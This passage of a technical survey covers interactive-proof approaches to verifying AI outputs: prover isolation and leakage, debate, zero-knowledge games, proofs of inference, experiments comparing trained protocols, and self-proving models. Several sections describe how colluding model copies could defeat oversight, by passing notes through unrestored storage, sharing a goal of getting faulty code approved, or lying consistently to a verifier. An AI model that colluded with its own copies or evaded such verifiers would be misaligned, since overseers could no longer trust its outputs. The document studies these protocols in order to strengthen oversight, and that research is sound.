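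Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on majority votes among up to 67 million guesses by a small network about a handwritten digit. At the largest size, the verifier needed about 80 of those guesses, with a soundness error of less than one in a trillion. This was an easy case because, as they acknowledge, the verifier could have estimated the majority from a similar sample without a prover. The prover was also an ordinary program that followed the protocol. Nobody has yet shown that a language model can keep the kind of record the protocol needs.

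Rewinding fails if the model can write to storage that the verifier does not restore. The model could leave a note in an outside file and read it after the rewind, like one suspect passing a message to another.

### How much leakage is too much

Even a small leak between the provers can break the colouring game. On the four-point graph, sending one bit per round lets them pass every check. They agree on two colourings, the first whose only bad edge is 3–4 and the second whose only bad edge is 1–2. If the verifier asks the edge prover about 3–4, that prover sends the other a 1, and both use the second colouring. Otherwise it sends a 0, and both use the first.

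Asadi and colleagues show that protocols with a low enough soundness error can withstand some leakage. They argue that isolated provers could use shared random numbers to guess the leaked bits in advance. A guess of ℓ bits would be right with probability 2^(−ℓ), and the provers would then do as well as if they had communicated. Leaking ℓ bits can therefore multiply the chance of passing by at most 2^ℓ. If isolated cheaters pass with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, ten leaked bits raise this to at most 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion.

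In the four-point colouring game, the verifier needs about eight extra rounds for each leaked bit. Allowing for ten leaked bits in total would take about 140 rounds instead of 60. If a bit leaks in every round, no number of rounds is enough.

Asadi and colleagues send many questions at once, which is harder to analyse because a prover can base its answer to one question on all the others it receives. A known theorem on parallel repetition guarantees that the chance of passing still falls exponentially with the number of questions, though more slowly. They use this to prove that two-prover protocols can still verify every problem in NEXP even if any fixed polynomial number of bits leaks. The questions must be longer than the leak, and the answers grow in proportion to it. Some limit on the leak is unavoidable, because provers who can leak an entire question are no more useful than one prover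 who sees everything.

Leakage does less damage if it can go only one way, as when the verifier collects one prover's answer before questioning the other. Asadi and colleagues show that in this setting any claim in NP has a protocol that withstands a constant number of leaked bits, and that question length grows only logarithmically with the size of the claim.

These results are more useful for faulty equipment that leaks a little information than for two copies of a model on a shared computer, where a single readable log could contain every question in full.

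### Nobody can see isolation in the answers

A verifier that receives consistent answers cannot tell whether the provers are truthful or communicating with each other. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in connection with its own protocol, which checks proofs that a logical formula has no solution. Such a proof can be exponentially longer than the formula, but the verifier's work grows only in proportion to the formula's length. On formulas with up to 250 variables, the verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional proof checker, but the provers had an overhead of about 150 times compared with a conventional solver.

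Czerner and colleagues write that a verifier cannot check whether two provers are independent or whether a single prover has no memory. They conclude that multi-prover protocols can provide safety but not security. Such protocols are therefore suitable for catching a buggy solver, but not an attacker who controls both provers.

One way to isolate provers is to place them far apart and require quick answers. *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* (2020) describes a three-colouring protocol with two verifiers, each paired with its own prover. If a prover's answer arrives before any signal could have brought that prover the other's question, the prover must have answered without knowing it. This works for simple devices that reply almost instantly. Two language models that each took a second to reply would have to be at least 300,000 kilometres apart, more than three-quarters of the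 distance to the Moon.

Even this would not stop provers that share entangled quantum particles, because entanglement can coordinate their answers in ways that no script can, even though it carries no messages. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* analyses a colouring game in which the verifier asks each prover for the colour of a single point. Cheating provers without entanglement fail with probability at least 1/(points + edges), which is 1/10 for a graph with four points and six edges. The paper also gives a family of graphs for which the game fails to catch cheating provers that share entanglement. Models on ordinary computers have no entanglement to share, so in practice the verifier has to trust the people and machines that keep them apart, rather than the provers themselves, to cut every ordinary channel.

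### Debate

The provers can also be opponents. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge who has seen the whole exchange picks the winner. In Hammond and Adam-Day's version, each debater's loss is the negative of the probability that the verifier picks its answer, and the verifier's loss is the negative of the probability that the answer it picks is correct.

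Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. Suppose Alice says there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are actually 172. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range. If she gives the correct figure of 97 for the numbers below 512, she has to claim 76 for the rest, which is one too many. Bob points to that half, and Alice has to split it again. After ten splits, only one number is left, and Alice is wrong about whether it is prime. The judge only has to check her additions and test that number. With 2¹⁰⁰ numbers to count, the debate would take 100 splits.

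This is an instance of a general theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, some efficient judge gets the right answer from an optimally played debate of polynomial length. One debater tries to make the judge say yes and the other no. The judge's rules can be chosen so that the debater defending the truth has a winning reply to every move. If the number of turns is fixed, debate reaches only a lower level of the polynomial hierarchy.

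The judge also doesn't need to read much of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much human oversight a debate needs by how many places in the transcript the judge has to look at. For every problem in PSPACE, a number proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough. For an input of a million bits, that logarithm is about 20.

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and whether real debaters behave like ideal ones depends on it. They regard the claim's truth as an empirical question for each setting. Their own evidence was a small experiment in which two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple classifier. With six pixels revealed, the classifier's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the agents chose them.

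### An opponent or a second witness

An opposing prover can find errors for the verifier. In the colouring game, the verifier has to find a bad edge by luck, which may take millions of rounds on a graph with a million edges. Suppose instead that Alice has to write down her whole colouring before Bob replies. Bob can search it for a bad edge and name it, so the judge only has to check two colours and needs neither luck nor secret questions. The debaters don't have to be kept apart, since each must hear the other to respond.

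Guan and colleagues note that the PSPACE result for debate still holds if the computation consults a black box, whereas IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP do not. So for tasks that depend on human judgement, the larger class NEXP in Hammond and Adam-Day's comparison is not a reason to prefer mnip.

Debate depends on at least one debater arguing for the truth and being able to find the flaw in a lie. If both give the same wrong answer, the judge has no disagreement to examine. The zero-sum reward is meant to prevent this, since either debater could win by switching to the right answer. But two copies of a model will not know to switch if they share the same mistaken belief, and they may choose not to if they share a goal outside the game, such as getting faulty code approved.

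Cross-examination is designed to handle collusion, and its soundness holds even if the provers have planned a lie together, as long as they are isolated from each other during questioning. Two copies of one model with the same hidden aim are therefore a greater threat to debate than to cross-examination. Communication between the provers is a normal part of debate, but it breaks the soundness of cross-examination.

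Complexity theorists knew long before AI debate that a truthful prover can help a verifier. Ben-Or and colleagues mention work from the same period by Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, in which a verifier consults several provers, at least one of which is trustworthy. With two such provers, the verifier can decide any problem in PSPACE.

Guan and colleagues object to this assumption because oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the models can be trusted. But unless some prover is truthful, no efficient protocol can check every computation that consults a black box, so their own method is limited to robust computations. If a single human judgement out of thousands could change the result, a small random sample would probably miss that judgement, but a truthful opponent could point it out.

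## Zero-knowledge variants: limiting what the verifier learns

Soundness protects the verifier from a lying prover, while zero knowledge protects the prover by letting the verifier learn only whether the claim is true. An ordinary written proof usually reveals more. *Verification in ML* (Kolli and Anand, 2026) gives the example of a number that is the product of two large primes. The simplest proof is to give the verifier the primes to multiply, but then the verifier also learns the factors, which it didn't need to know.

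### What the verifier could have written alone

The definition of "nothing else" uses a simulator, an efficient program that never communicates with the prover. If a simulator given only the fact that the claim is true can generate transcripts that look just like those of real exchanges, then the verifier could have generated them too. It therefore learns nothing from the real exchange except that the claim is true.

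In Hammond and Adam-Day's version, a prover p is zero-knowledge with error ε_k if, for every verifier v′, there is a simulator z such that

max over true claims x of ½ Σₘ | P(p and v′ produce transcript m on x) − P(z produces m on x) | ≤ ε_k

This formula takes the absolute difference between each transcript's probability in a real exchange and its probability in a simulated one, adds up these differences, and halves the total. The result, called the statistical distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no transcript in common. Suppose there are only two transcripts, which real exchanges produce with probability 0.5 each and the simulator produces with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The distance is then (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. Someone who sees one transcript, equally likely to be real or simulated, can correctly guess which it is at most 65% of the time.

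Zero knowledge is perfect if the distance is 0. In a weaker version, computational zero knowledge, the distributions may differ as long as no efficient program can tell them apart.

A simulator can imitate a convincing exchange without having a proof because it may write the parts of the transcript in any order. Suppose a prover knows how to relabel one graph to get another and wants to keep the relabelling secret. It sends the verifier a copy of one graph with its labels freshly shuffled. The verifier tosses a coin to pick one of the two original graphs and asks for the relabelling that turns it into the shuffled copy. If the original graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled copy matches at most one of them, so a cheating prover fails at least half the time.

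The simulator tosses the coin first and then shuffles whichever graph the coin picked, so it always has the right relabelling. Its transcripts have exactly the same distribution as real ones. A cheating prover can't use this trick because it has to send the shuffled graph before it sees the coin. A saved transcript is not evidence for anyone else, since the verifier could have forged it by running the simulator.

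### A verifier that breaks the rules

The protocol for proving that two graphs are not isomorphic shows why the definition has to cover every verifier. An honest verifier picks one of the graphs by a secret coin toss, shuffles it and asks the prover which graph it picked. It already knows the answer, so it learns nothing from the reply. A simulator can follow the same steps and record the result of the coin toss as the prover's reply, so the distance between the simulated and real exchanges is 0.

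Gozon and Tian point out that a dishonest verifier can send a third graph that it got elsewhere. The prover's reply then reveals which of the two original graphs the third one matches. A simulator would have to compute this without the prover, and no polynomial-time method is known. The protocol is therefore zero-knowledge only against honest verifiers.

To fix this, the verifier first proves that it knows how to make its graph by shuffling one of the two original graphs. This proof must itself be zero-knowledge, because the protocol is sound only if the verifier's choice of graph stays secret from the prover.

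Encryption extends zero knowledge to every problem in NP. In the three-colouring protocol, the prover randomly swaps the names of the colours, encrypts the colour of each point separately and sends the results to the verifier. The verifier picks an edge, and the prover decrypts the colours at its two ends. If the prover is honest, the verifier sees only two different random colours. Encryption stops the prover from changing its colouring after hearing the question, as isolation does in the two-prover game. Kolli and Anand cite a 1986 theorem that such proofs exist for all of NP if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The secrecy is computational, so a verifier with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and read the colouring.

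### The zk-nip game

Hammond and Adam-Day's zk-nip game adds two players to nip. A prying verifier questions the prover and tries to draw out transcripts that are hard to imitate. A simulator receives the claim and the correct answer, and tries to imitate those transcripts. The leakage is the statistical distance between the real and simulated transcripts on the input where that distance is largest. The inputs include false claims as well as true ones, which makes this definition stricter than the classical one. The simulator's loss is the leakage and the prying verifier's loss is its negative, so the game between them is zero-sum.

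The prover's loss also includes the leakage, so weighting leakage too heavily can reward a prover for proving nothing. A prover that always sends the same message is trivial to imitate, so it leaks nothing, but it also proves nothing. Suppose that honest proving has a nip loss of −0.1 and a leakage of 0.5, and that the deciding verifier rejects every claim when it receives only the constant message, which gives the prover a nip loss of 1 and no leakage. If leakage has a weight of 1, the total loss is 0.4 for honest proving and 1 for the constant message. If the weight is 3, the totals are 1.4 and 1, so the constant message gives the prover a lower loss.

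Hammond and Adam-Day therefore rank the prover's objectives. The prover first minimises its nip loss, then picks the strategy with the least leakage among those that achieve the minimum loss.

If the task has a valid proof system with error ε_k, their Theorem 12 shows that every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium of zk-nip, with the deciding verifier moving first and the prover second, is a valid proof system with at most that error. Unlike Theorem 8, this result holds in only one direction, because a zero-knowledge system need not be an equilibrium. For example, secrecy only requires that a good simulator exists, and the simulator in the game may be a poor one.

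The ranking doesn't fully solve the problem of the silent prover, because Theorem 12 uses the same large tolerances as Theorem 8. If a perfect proof system exists, the prover's nip loss may be almost 1 above its best. The prover could then give a real proof in 1% of exchanges and send a constant message in the rest. This system is still valid, with a completeness error of 0.99 and a soundness error of 0, and it leaks only a hundredth as much as one that always gives a real proof. But a verifier that repeats the exchange will get a full proof after 100 attempts on average, along with everything the proof reveals. The ranking ensures useful proofs only if the prover has to come close to its best nip loss.

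Hammond and Adam-Day also assign zk-nip to PSPACE, the same class as nip. That is doubtful if the leakage has to be small, because complexity theorists have strong evidence that even the hardest problems in NP have no proofs with small statistical leakage. Computational zero knowledge would avoid this obstacle, but the game's loss measures statistical distance.

### A test on small graphs

The only published test of zk-nip appears to be Hammond and Adam-Day's own, on deciding whether two small graphs are isomorphic. They varied the weight on leakage in the prover's loss and measured the mean difference between a transcript's probability in real and simulated exchanges. The difference tended to fall as the weight rose, which they take as a sign that training reaches equilibria with less leakage.

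The test used a weighted sum instead of the ranked objective, so the prover may have leaked less only because it proved less. Ruling this out would require the deciding verifier's accuracy at each weight, which the published plot doesn't show.

Averaging over inputs can also hide a large leak on a rare input, and averaging over transcripts can make a large leak look small. Suppose real exchanges are spread evenly over 100 transcripts and simulated ones over 100 others. Anyone who knows the two lists can tell real from simulated every time, yet each transcript's probability differs by only 0.01 between the two distributions.

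Even a worst-case measurement would depend on how well the two extra networks were trained. If the simulator imitates badly, the measured leakage is too high, because a better simulator might have succeeded. If the prying verifier's questions are poor, the measured leakage is too low. In the protocol for non-isomorphic graphs, for example, a prying verifier that never sent a third graph would find no leak. The measurement is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true leakage.

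Training new verifiers to extract extra information from a frozen prover would make missed leaks less likely but could not rule them out. In classical protocols, a mathematician describes a simulator and proves that it works for every efficient verifier, but nobody has done this for a trained prover.

### What secrecy would protect

Hammond and Adam-Day suggest using zero knowledge to prevent people from copying a model by querying it, to protect private information, and to keep AI systems from picking up dangerous capabilities from one another.

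The first use is limited because zero knowledge does not hide the answers. Knockoff Nets, the attack that Hammond and Adam-Day cite, trains a copy of a model on the model's answers to many queries. An attacker could still collect those answers through zk-nip. The protocol would hide only the supporting arguments, although these can also be valuable for training a copy.

Private information is a better fit for zero knowledge, provided that only the prover has it. In zk-nip both parties see the whole input, so a patient's record in the input is not protected from the verifier. Gozon and Tian describe a case that fits, an auction with encrypted bids. Everyone can see the encrypted bids, but only the prover can decrypt them, and it can prove who bid the most without revealing any of the amounts.

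When knowledge is dangerous, even a yes-or-no answer may reveal too much. Suppose a verifier may ask whether a program would break into a particular server. It can keep submitting programs until the answer is yes, and it then has a working attack, even if every proof was perfectly zero-knowledge. Limiting which questions it may ask, and how many, would matter more than hiding the proofs.

Secrecy also conflicts with the aim of most of the other protocols. A Merlin–Arthur classifier is useful because a person can see the feature behind a decision. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains a model to turn another model's answer into a faithful account that a verifier can check. When a prover shows that a program is faulty, the programmer usually wants to know which input makes it fail. A zero-knowledge proof would establish that the fault exists without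 revealing that input. Zero knowledge therefore suits cases where the verifier needs only the verdict and the prover has a legitimate reason to keep the rest secret.

### Proofs that a particular model ran

Cryptographic proofs of AI inference already use zero knowledge for a different purpose. A company that sells access to a model could save money by secretly answering with a smaller one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The commitment fixes the model's weights without revealing them.

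Such a proof is a file that anyone can check later, unlike a transcript from an interactive protocol. A hash function, which scrambles data unpredictably, generates the verifier's questions from what the prover has already committed to. The prover can't choose the questions, but soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power.

These proofs have advanced quickly. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of AI governance methods from September, found that none of four vendors offered them and that they took too much computation for commercial use with leading models. In November, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described FlashProve's results on a model with 400 billion parameters. FlashProve hides the weights, and each proof is about 19 megabytes. Proving is still slow, however. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that it takes about 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as processing the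 same text on an ordinary serving system.

Solberg's own system, Sable, is not zero-knowledge, and each proof reveals a little about the model's weights. After about 20,000 proofs, the accumulated information would expose the weights of a secret model, so Solberg recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

Even a missing proof can leak information. FlashProve uses an integer version of the model, which sometimes produces a different next word than the version the provider normally runs. When this happens, an honest provider can't prove its response. Song points out that these failures depend on the model's hidden calculations, so an outsider who counts them over many requests can learn something about those calculations.

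A proof of inference shows that the committed model gave an answer, not that the answer is right. If the model answers that there are 173 primes below 1,024, the proof will still be valid, although the correct number is 172. Song also says that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee the truth of information from outside tools.

Proofs of inference could still help with the hiring audit discussed earlier. If the company had to commit to the audited Merlin and Arthur and prove that each decision came from them, the auditor's findings would apply to the decisions job applicants receive.

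## What happened when the protocols were trained and compared

In theory, the two-prover game mnip can check the widest range of problems, followed by nip and debate, then single-message games. Hammond and Adam-Day trained networks with these protocols to compare them in practice. One task was to decide whether two small graphs are isomorphic, and the other was to decide whether a Python program is correct. The language models in the second task date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's, so the results are better evidence about the training methods than about what such protocols could achieve now.

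### A verifier with a known blind spot

The graph task let Hammond and Adam-Day control how much the verifier could work out alone. They generated 10,000 pairs of random graphs with 7 to 11 points each, half of them isomorphic, and kept a fifth of the pairs for testing.

The control comes from the Weisfeiler–Leman test, a quick way to show that two graphs differ. Every point starts with the same label, and in each round it gets a new one based on its old label and those of its neighbours. After one round, the label gives the number of lines at the point. After two, it also reflects the number of lines at each neighbour. If the two graphs ever have different collections of labels, they are not isomorphic. The test never separates some pairs of graphs. For example, every point in the six-point ring and the two triangles has two neighbours, so all the points have the same label in every round.

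Both players were graph neural networks, which pass information between neighbouring points, one step per layer. Each layer can do at most one round of the test. The prover had five layers and the verifier two. Of the non-isomorphic pairs, 10% needed one round to separate, 20% needed two, and 70% needed more. The verifier alone could therefore recognise at most 30% of the non-isomorphic pairs. If it recognised all of those and called the remaining pairs isomorphic, it would be right 65% of the time.

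It might do better by learning which kinds of graph appear in the hard pairs, since half of the isomorphic pairs used newly generated graphs that may look different. But even if it could identify the hard kinds perfectly, this would only bring it to about 82%.

### Why only nip worked on graphs

Hammond and Adam-Day trained each protocol for 5,000 steps with ten random seeds. With nip, verifiers learned to classify "valid instances" almost perfectly. If that covers non-isomorphic pairs as well as isomorphic ones, they must have been getting information from the prover. The one-message game, debate and mnip brought no improvement. (The Merlin–Arthur game was not part of this comparison.)

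Their explanation is that nip suits a simple strategy. The verifier picks a random point in one graph, asks the prover for a similar point in the other, and takes a good match as a sign that the graphs are isomorphic. In the one-message game, the verifier can't ask questions. With two provers, it can ask questions, but the strategy is harder to learn.

The verifier can't settle a hard pair with a single question of this kind, though, because both graphs still have the same collection of labels after two rounds of the test. For any point the verifier picks, a dishonest prover can find one in the other graph that a two-layer network can't distinguish from it.

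Linked questions would work better. Suppose the prover matches point 3 with point 8. The verifier can then ask about the neighbours of point 3, whose partners must all be neighbours of point 8. If the graphs are not isomorphic, some such check must eventually fail, because a matching that passed them all would be an isomorphism.

Hammond and Adam-Day don't establish whether their verifiers learned to link questions or their provers never learned to cheat well. Retraining the prover against a frozen verifier, as Anil and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations, but Hammond and Adam-Day report no such test.

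The other three protocols probably failed more because of training than because of their rules. Hammond and Adam-Day also varied the verifier's width and depth. Under nip, larger verifiers could solve the task even when the prover sent random messages, and a trained prover helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the task alone. Under the other protocols, extra depth made little difference. A deep enough verifier could have ignored the provers and solved the task itself under any rules, so something in the training must have stopped it from learning to.

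The dataset size may also have favoured nip. Its accuracy jumped when the dataset reached 10,000 pairs, the size Hammond and Adam-Day used for the comparison, and the other protocols might need more data.

### Finding a seven-character bug

The programs came from APPS, a collection of programming problems with human-written solutions and automatic tests. For each of 4,877 problems, Hammond and Adam-Day took two solutions and had GPT-4o-mini hide a bug in one of them. The altered program had to be valid Python and fail at least one test. Half of the bugs changed at most seven characters.

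GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifiers, exchanging messages of up to 150 words. In nip, the verifier was warned in its instructions that the program had a 50% chance of containing a bug and that the prover would argue for acceptance either way.

The comparison covered a verifier working alone, the one-message game, a Merlin–Arthur game, debate, nip and mnip. In this Merlin–Arthur game, Merlin and Morgana wrote arguments, whereas in the original they reveal parts of the input. Wäldchen and colleagues' guarantee depends on Morgana being unable to show a feature that the input doesn't contain. Here she can write any sentence about any program, so the guarantee does not carry over.

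All five protocols beat the verifier working alone. The gains were modest, and the largest, for nip and mnip, were "around 11%". Hammond and Adam-Day don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. If the verifier alone were right 60% of the time, a gain of 11 points would raise that to 71%, while a relative gain of 11% would raise it to about 67%.

Small differences between the protocols deserve little weight. The test set was a tenth of the data, about 975 programs, so an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points from the choice of programs alone.

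Nip and mnip outperformed the other protocols largely on completeness. Hammond and Adam-Day report that they had a lower false negative rate than the other protocols and a high true positive rate. A verifier that rejects fewer correct programs necessarily accepts more of them, so these two rates reflect the same strength and are not evidence that nip or mnip caught more bugs.

### How the verifiers learned to reject

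Debate and the verifier working alone had the opposite problem. They accepted few programs to begin with, and training made this worse.

The cause is expert iteration, which trains the verifier only on conversations that ended in a correct verdict. In each of the eight rounds, Hammond and Adam-Day used another tenth of the data and fine-tuned the original models on all the successful conversations so far. Suppose the verifier judges 1,000 programs, half of them correct, and accepts 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the faulty ones. It correctly accepts 150 programs and correctly rejects 450, so the training data contain three rejections for every acceptance. The 350 correct programs it wrongly rejected, which could teach it the most, are left out.

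This filter would preserve the bias but not obviously increase it, since the verifier in the example was already rejecting 80% of programs. Hammond and Adam-Day still saw acceptance rates fall further, perhaps because fine-tuning on lopsided data makes a model give its most common answer even more often.

Hammond and Adam-Day suspect that debate has an additional feature that pushes the verifier towards rejection, which is that the debater arguing that the program is faulty has the easier job. That debater needs to point to only one bad line, while the other has to defend every line.

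Their remedy, "stabilised" expert iteration, initially replaces the verifier's verdicts with the true labels in 80% of the conversations and keeps all of these, whether or not the original verdict was right. The remaining 20% go through the usual filter. In the example, the training data would then contain a nearly balanced 430 acceptances and 490 rejections. The share with replaced verdicts falls steadily to zero during training. The provers train as before.

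The remedy largely stopped the drift. It also made the verifier working alone much more accurate, probably because training on true labels is close to ordinary supervised learning. The interactive protocols' average accuracy changed little, rising for some and falling for others.

### How much of the gain belongs to the protocol?

Part of the original 11% therefore came from a training method that put the verifier working alone at a disadvantage. In their discussion, Hammond and Adam-Day don't quantify the lead that remains when both sides use the better method, although that is the fairer comparison.

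Correcting a verifier's bias can improve its accuracy considerably even if the verifier gets no better at telling correct programs from faulty ones. Suppose it gives each program a score, the scores of correct and faulty programs follow two bell curves of equal width, and it accepts programs above a threshold. With a strict threshold, it accepts 20% of the correct programs and 5% of the faulty ones, so its accuracy is 57.5%. With the best threshold, it accepts about 66% of the correct programs and 34% of the faulty ones, which raises its accuracy to about 66% but means it accepts nearly seven times as many faulty programs.

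A prover that always argues for acceptance could have this effect on a verifier that rejects too much. Untrained verifiers were also more accurate with a prover than alone at all three of the dataset's difficulty levels, which is some evidence that interaction helps apart from the training problem. But the untrained verifier working alone was already biased toward rejecting, even after extensive work on its instructions, so the same explanation could apply.

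A useful control would be a prover that argues for acceptance without access to the program. If the verifier improved just as much, the gain would come from being pushed to accept rather than from the prover's information about the program. The graph experiment included this kind of control, a random prover, but the code experiment did not.

### Mistakes that repetition cannot fix

Hammond and Adam-Day treat the number of programs that a verifier got wrong in all ten runs as a sign of worst-case performance, the subject of Theorem 8. This number was much lower for most protocols than for the verifier working alone, and it was lowest for mnip.

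The count depends on consistency as well as accuracy. A verifier that tosses a coin is useless, but it will almost never be wrong ten times in a row. After training, the verifier working alone tended to be either right or wrong in nearly all runs on a given program. With most of the interactive protocols, verdicts varied about as much as before training, so the lower counts for these protocols may partly reflect less consistent verdicts.

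Variation between a verifier's runs is useful only if most of the verdicts on a program are correct. The number of programs that a verifier gets wrong in more than half of its runs would therefore be a better guide to what majority voting can achieve.

Stabilised training reduced the always-wrong count for every protocol, and debate did particularly well. This changes the ranking again:

| Task and training | Measure | Result |
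|---|---|---|
| Graphs, reinforcement learning | Accuracy | Only nip improves |
| Programs, plain expert iteration | Accuracy | nip and mnip gain most |
| Programs, plain expert iteration | Wrong in all ten runs | mnip has the fewest |
| Programs, stabilised expert iteration | Wrong in all ten runs | All improve, debate does particularly well |

The results do not clearly match the protocols' theoretical ranking. The strongest protocol in theory, mnip, failed on graphs and was about as accurate as nip on programs. Debate's results were poor until the training method changed.

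### What the models said to each other

The published conversations give little sign that the verifiers learned to question provers as a classical verifier would. In one example with a trained nip pair, the verifier asks how the code handles negative numbers, ties and a one-element list. The prover replies each time that the code handles them, and the verifier accepts. A dishonest prover could give the same answers about a faulty program. A trace of the code on a particular input would be harder to fake, because the verifier could check the steps.

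In both published mnip conversations, the verifier asks the two provers different questions, so it can never compare their answers to the same question. If this is typical, cross-examination contributes little to mnip's results, and having a second adviser contributes more. These examples are too few to show whether it is typical, but anyone with the full set of conversations could check.

Debaters in this experiment also had fixed sides. This ensures that one debater always argues for the right verdict, which debate needs, but it works only because the question has two possible answers. Hammond and Adam-Day did not test versions in which provers choose what to argue for.

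### The distance from the theorems

Neither experiment trained for the worst case or used the Stackelberg methods, so their results neither confirm Theorem 8 nor count against it. The error rates are also averages, measured only against provers that had trained alongside the verifier.

Copying successful conversations may be a weak way to train a verifier. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies how to learn a verifier for a fixed model that responds to feedback. It proves that imitating a perfect verifier's transcripts can fail where learning through interaction succeeds. Expert iteration is less prone to this problem because it generates new conversations in every round, but it still trains only on the successful ones.

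Hammond and Adam-Day concluded in the slides for their 2025 conference talk that training algorithms still needed much improvement. They planned to test new algorithms, tasks and protocols, as well as the effects of scale.

### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated either comparison with newer models. Some of the later work is theoretical, such as the single-prover alternatives to debate from Chen and colleagues. The closest experiment, *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), uses a similar conversation but doesn't train the models. One language model, the prover, answered a question and supported its answer with three to five smaller claims. A second, the verifier, challenged the weakest claim for up to 12 turns, until it accepted or rejected the answer. The researchers counted an answer as reliable if the verifier accepted it and the prover had never changed it.

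On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier marked 77% of answers as reliable. Of these, 84% were right, about 30 percentage points more than among the remaining answers. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini marked only 43% of answers as reliable, but nearly 98% of those were right.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, the signal could vanish or even reverse with weaker pairs of models, so that accepted answers were right less often than rejected ones. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to verifiers that know too little about the subject to judge the arguments. The provers were defending answers they had chosen themselves, so the experiment tests whether a verifier notices honest mistakes. In nip, the prover argues for acceptance even when the program is faulty.

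Newer models also have trouble acting as the honest prover. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had AI agents prove true claims to fixed verifier programs with a soundness error of at most about 1 in 8 million. On 40 tasks with several rounds of messages, including proofs that two graphs are not isomorphic, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on an average of 21 and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra on about 9.

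In the runs that Shu and colleagues analysed, many of the failures had little to do with mathematics. Terra made mistakes in following the protocol or using its tools on 45% of the tasks, and Sol did so on 17.5%. Both sometimes found the right method but failed to complete the proof. These agents faced a verifier with fixed, published rules, whereas a prover in nip has to learn what convinces a verifier that changes from round to round.

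## Self-proving models: definition, training and the greatest-common-divisor experiment

General-purpose AI agents can fail to convince a fixed verifier program even when their claims are true. Amit and colleagues train each self-proving model to convince one such verifier.

Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly used prover-verifier games during training, to make a model's outputs easier to check. The verifier of a self-proving model instead checks each answer when someone wants to use it.

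### Verifiability

The definition needs a ground truth, which is the function that gives the right answer to each input, and a distribution μ of typical inputs. It also needs a verifier V and a model with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The model's Verifiability is

ver(θ) = Pr [ V accepts the model's answer to x after questioning the model ]

The probability is over the input x drawn from μ, the verifier's coin tosses and any randomness in the model's answer and replies. A model is β-self-proving if its Verifiability is at least β.

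The model has to get the answer right and then prove it to the verifier V. Suppose it answers 950 of 1,000 typical questions correctly but can prove only 800 of those answers, and V accepts none of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 95% and its Verifiability is 80%.

High Verifiability guarantees high accuracy if the verifier is sound. Let c be the probability that the model's answer is correct, and let s be the soundness error. V accepts a correct answer with probability at most 1 and a wrong one with probability at most s, so

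β ≤ c + s(1 − c) ≤ c + s

and therefore c ≥ β − s. A model with a Verifiability of 0.96 and a verifier with a soundness error of 0.01 must be right at least 95% of the time. Keeping the factor 1 − c gives the slightly stronger bound (β − s)/(1 − s), which matters only when s is large. With β = 0.6 and s = 0.5, it guarantees an accuracy of 20% instead of 10%.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can be right every time without being able to prove any of its answers. Training for accuracy alone therefore isn't enough to make a model self-proving.

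Verifiability is also specific to one verifier. A model that can prove its greatest common divisors to one program may be unable to prove them to another that requires a different kind of proof. In the lecture *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026), one of the method's inventors, lists as an open problem whether a single model could learn to satisfy a class of verifiers, given the code of each.

Other protocols prove claims about a model's average performance but don't show whether any particular answer is right. In 2021, Goldwasser, Rothblum and others showed how a learner can prove that its trained model is accurate on most inputs. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes proofs of statistical claims about a model. The honest prover only has to run evaluations, which the model's owner can do directly, so nobody has to train the model to produce proofs.

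### What acceptance and rejection mean

Soundness covers every input and every prover, whereas Verifiability is an average over typical inputs for one trained model. If a model trained on numbers up to 10,000 is tested on seven-digit numbers, its Verifiability may fall to nearly zero, but the soundness error stays the same.

Most accepted answers can be wrong even when the soundness error is low. Suppose a model answers only 1% of questions correctly and proves all of those answers, and the soundness error is 5%. V accepts the 1% that are right and up to 5% of the other 99%, so as many as 83% of the accepted answers could be wrong. High Verifiability prevents this. If the soundness error is s and Verifiability is β, V accepts wrong answers to at most a fraction s of all questions and correct answers to at least a fraction β, so at most s/β of the accepted answers are wrong. With s at 5% and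 β at 0.96, that is about 5%, and repeating the proof lowers it further.

A rejection is harder to interpret, because the answer may be wrong or the model may have failed to prove a correct one. In the first version of their work, Amit and colleagues suggest that the user ask the model again or find a better model. Asking again carries a small risk if the verifier can make mistakes, because it could accept a wrong answer on any attempt. If the chance of this is at most s per attempt, the chance of accepting any wrong answer over k attempts is at most k times s.

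Classical completeness is of little use for a trained model because it guarantees nothing about a prover that deviates even slightly from the honest one. For example, the verifier usually rejects a proof with one wrong digit, just as it would reject a random string.

### Answers that are nearly right

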